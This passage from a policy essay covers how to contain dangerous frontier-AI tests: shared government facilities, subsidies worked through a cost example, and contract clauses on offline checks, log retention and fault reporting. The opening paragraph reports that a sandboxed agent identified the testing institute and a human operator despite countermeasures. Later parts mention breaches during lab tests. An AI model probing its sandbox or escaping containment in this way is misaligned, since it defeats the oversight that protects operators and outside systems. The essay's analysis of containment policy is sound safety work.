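UK AISI's record shows the limits of good tools. In April it put an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes, and the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity despite the initial countermeasures. In early July it described using frontier models to search its research platform for configuration errors. But a search for accidental errors could hardly have prevented the incident three weeks later, because staff had left the connection open on purpose.

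A government could also build a secure facility where several labs could run their most dangerous tests. The labs would share the cost of an isolated cluster, and the staff would gain experience with every lab's models. NIST launched a testbed programme in July that evaluates models on data it keeps hidden from developers. Hiding the data makes the measurements more trustworthy, but the programme doesn't provide containment. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could in principle host dangerous tests if the state paid for it.

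Labs would have reason to hesitate before using a public testing facility. They would have to move an unreleased model, worth billions of dollars, onto someone else's machines, and they might have to wait their turn. Labs run tests throughout training, so the facility could realistically take only the most dangerous tests. It would also be a tempting target for spies, and one mistake there could affect every lab that used it.

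Politics can interrupt access too. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that UK AISI sees models before release under voluntary agreements. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it completed a review. The institute was testing the latest models again by mid-October, but a lab that relied on a foreign facility for its riskiest tests could lose access when it needed to run them.

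### Subsidies

Subsidies work best when a large upfront cost deters investment. In the Gordon–Loeb example, containment was worth about $9.4 million to a lab, so the lab refused to pay $10 million for the isolated cluster it needed first. With a grant of about $0.7 million, the lab would buy the cluster and spend another $4.3 million on containment, and society would be about $122 million better off.

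Getting a lab to spend the amount that is best for everyone would cost taxpayers much more. If the government paid half of each dollar spent on containment, the lab in the example without a cluster would raise its spending from $4.3 million to $6.9 million. To raise it to the best amount, $18 million, the government would have to pay 90%, or $16.2 million, because outsiders bear 90% of the harm from a breach.

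A subsidy of that size would make the public pay for protection from a company's own experiments. It would also make dangerous tests cheaper for the lab, whereas a fine or a liability rule puts the cost on the lab and gives it a reason to run fewer of them. The largest labs don't need the money, but each has a good reason to exaggerate its need, since only the lab knows what containment is worth to it.

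The case for public funding is stronger for organisations that can't earn anything from the models they test, such as universities, nonprofit evaluators and public institutes. Current public funding mostly supports research. UK AISI's Alignment Project, for instance, had raised £27 million by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects on how to make AI systems behave as intended. A small part of such a budget could pay for isolated machines and someone to monitor them.

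A government could also require an evaluator that accepts a grant for a cluster to publish its designs, report its failures and let other approved testers use it. UK AISI already does some of this voluntarily. It described its security changes after the July incident in the hope of helping others doing similar work.

### Contracts with evaluators

A lab can make some improvements without a new law by writing them into its contract with whoever runs its tests. A contract with Irregular, for example, could have named the party responsible for checking that the machines were offline and required a record of the check before every run. Participants in NIST's workshop similarly wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, according to MeriTalk.

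The contract should also set how long the evaluator keeps its logs. If the records of Anthropic's tests had been kept for only 30 days, its search in July would have missed the earliest breach, and the victim might never have learned who had broken in. Keeping logs for a year or more would be safer, though long transcripts take up space and may contain stolen personal data. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new recommendations on evidence with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident.

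A duty to report faults found later is at least as important. A clause requiring the evaluator to warn every affected client within 24 hours would let each client stop its tests and search its records. It would also make one client's checks more useful to the others.

Evaluators may resist such a clause because they would have to tell every client about their mistake. A lab could make the clause easier to accept by promising not to end the contract over a fault the evaluator reports promptly, while keeping the right to end it over one the evaluator hides. The lab shouldn't promise to overlook repeated faults.

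The lab and the evaluator write a testing contract for their own benefit, and neither represents the people whose systems an agent might attack. A lab that gains little from containment will not bargain hard for it. Governments could partly correct this by requiring a few standard terms on checks, logs and warnings in any contract to test a frontier model with its safeguards off. Public institutes could adopt the same terms immediately for the tests they commission, and large customers could ask labs to show that their contracts include them.
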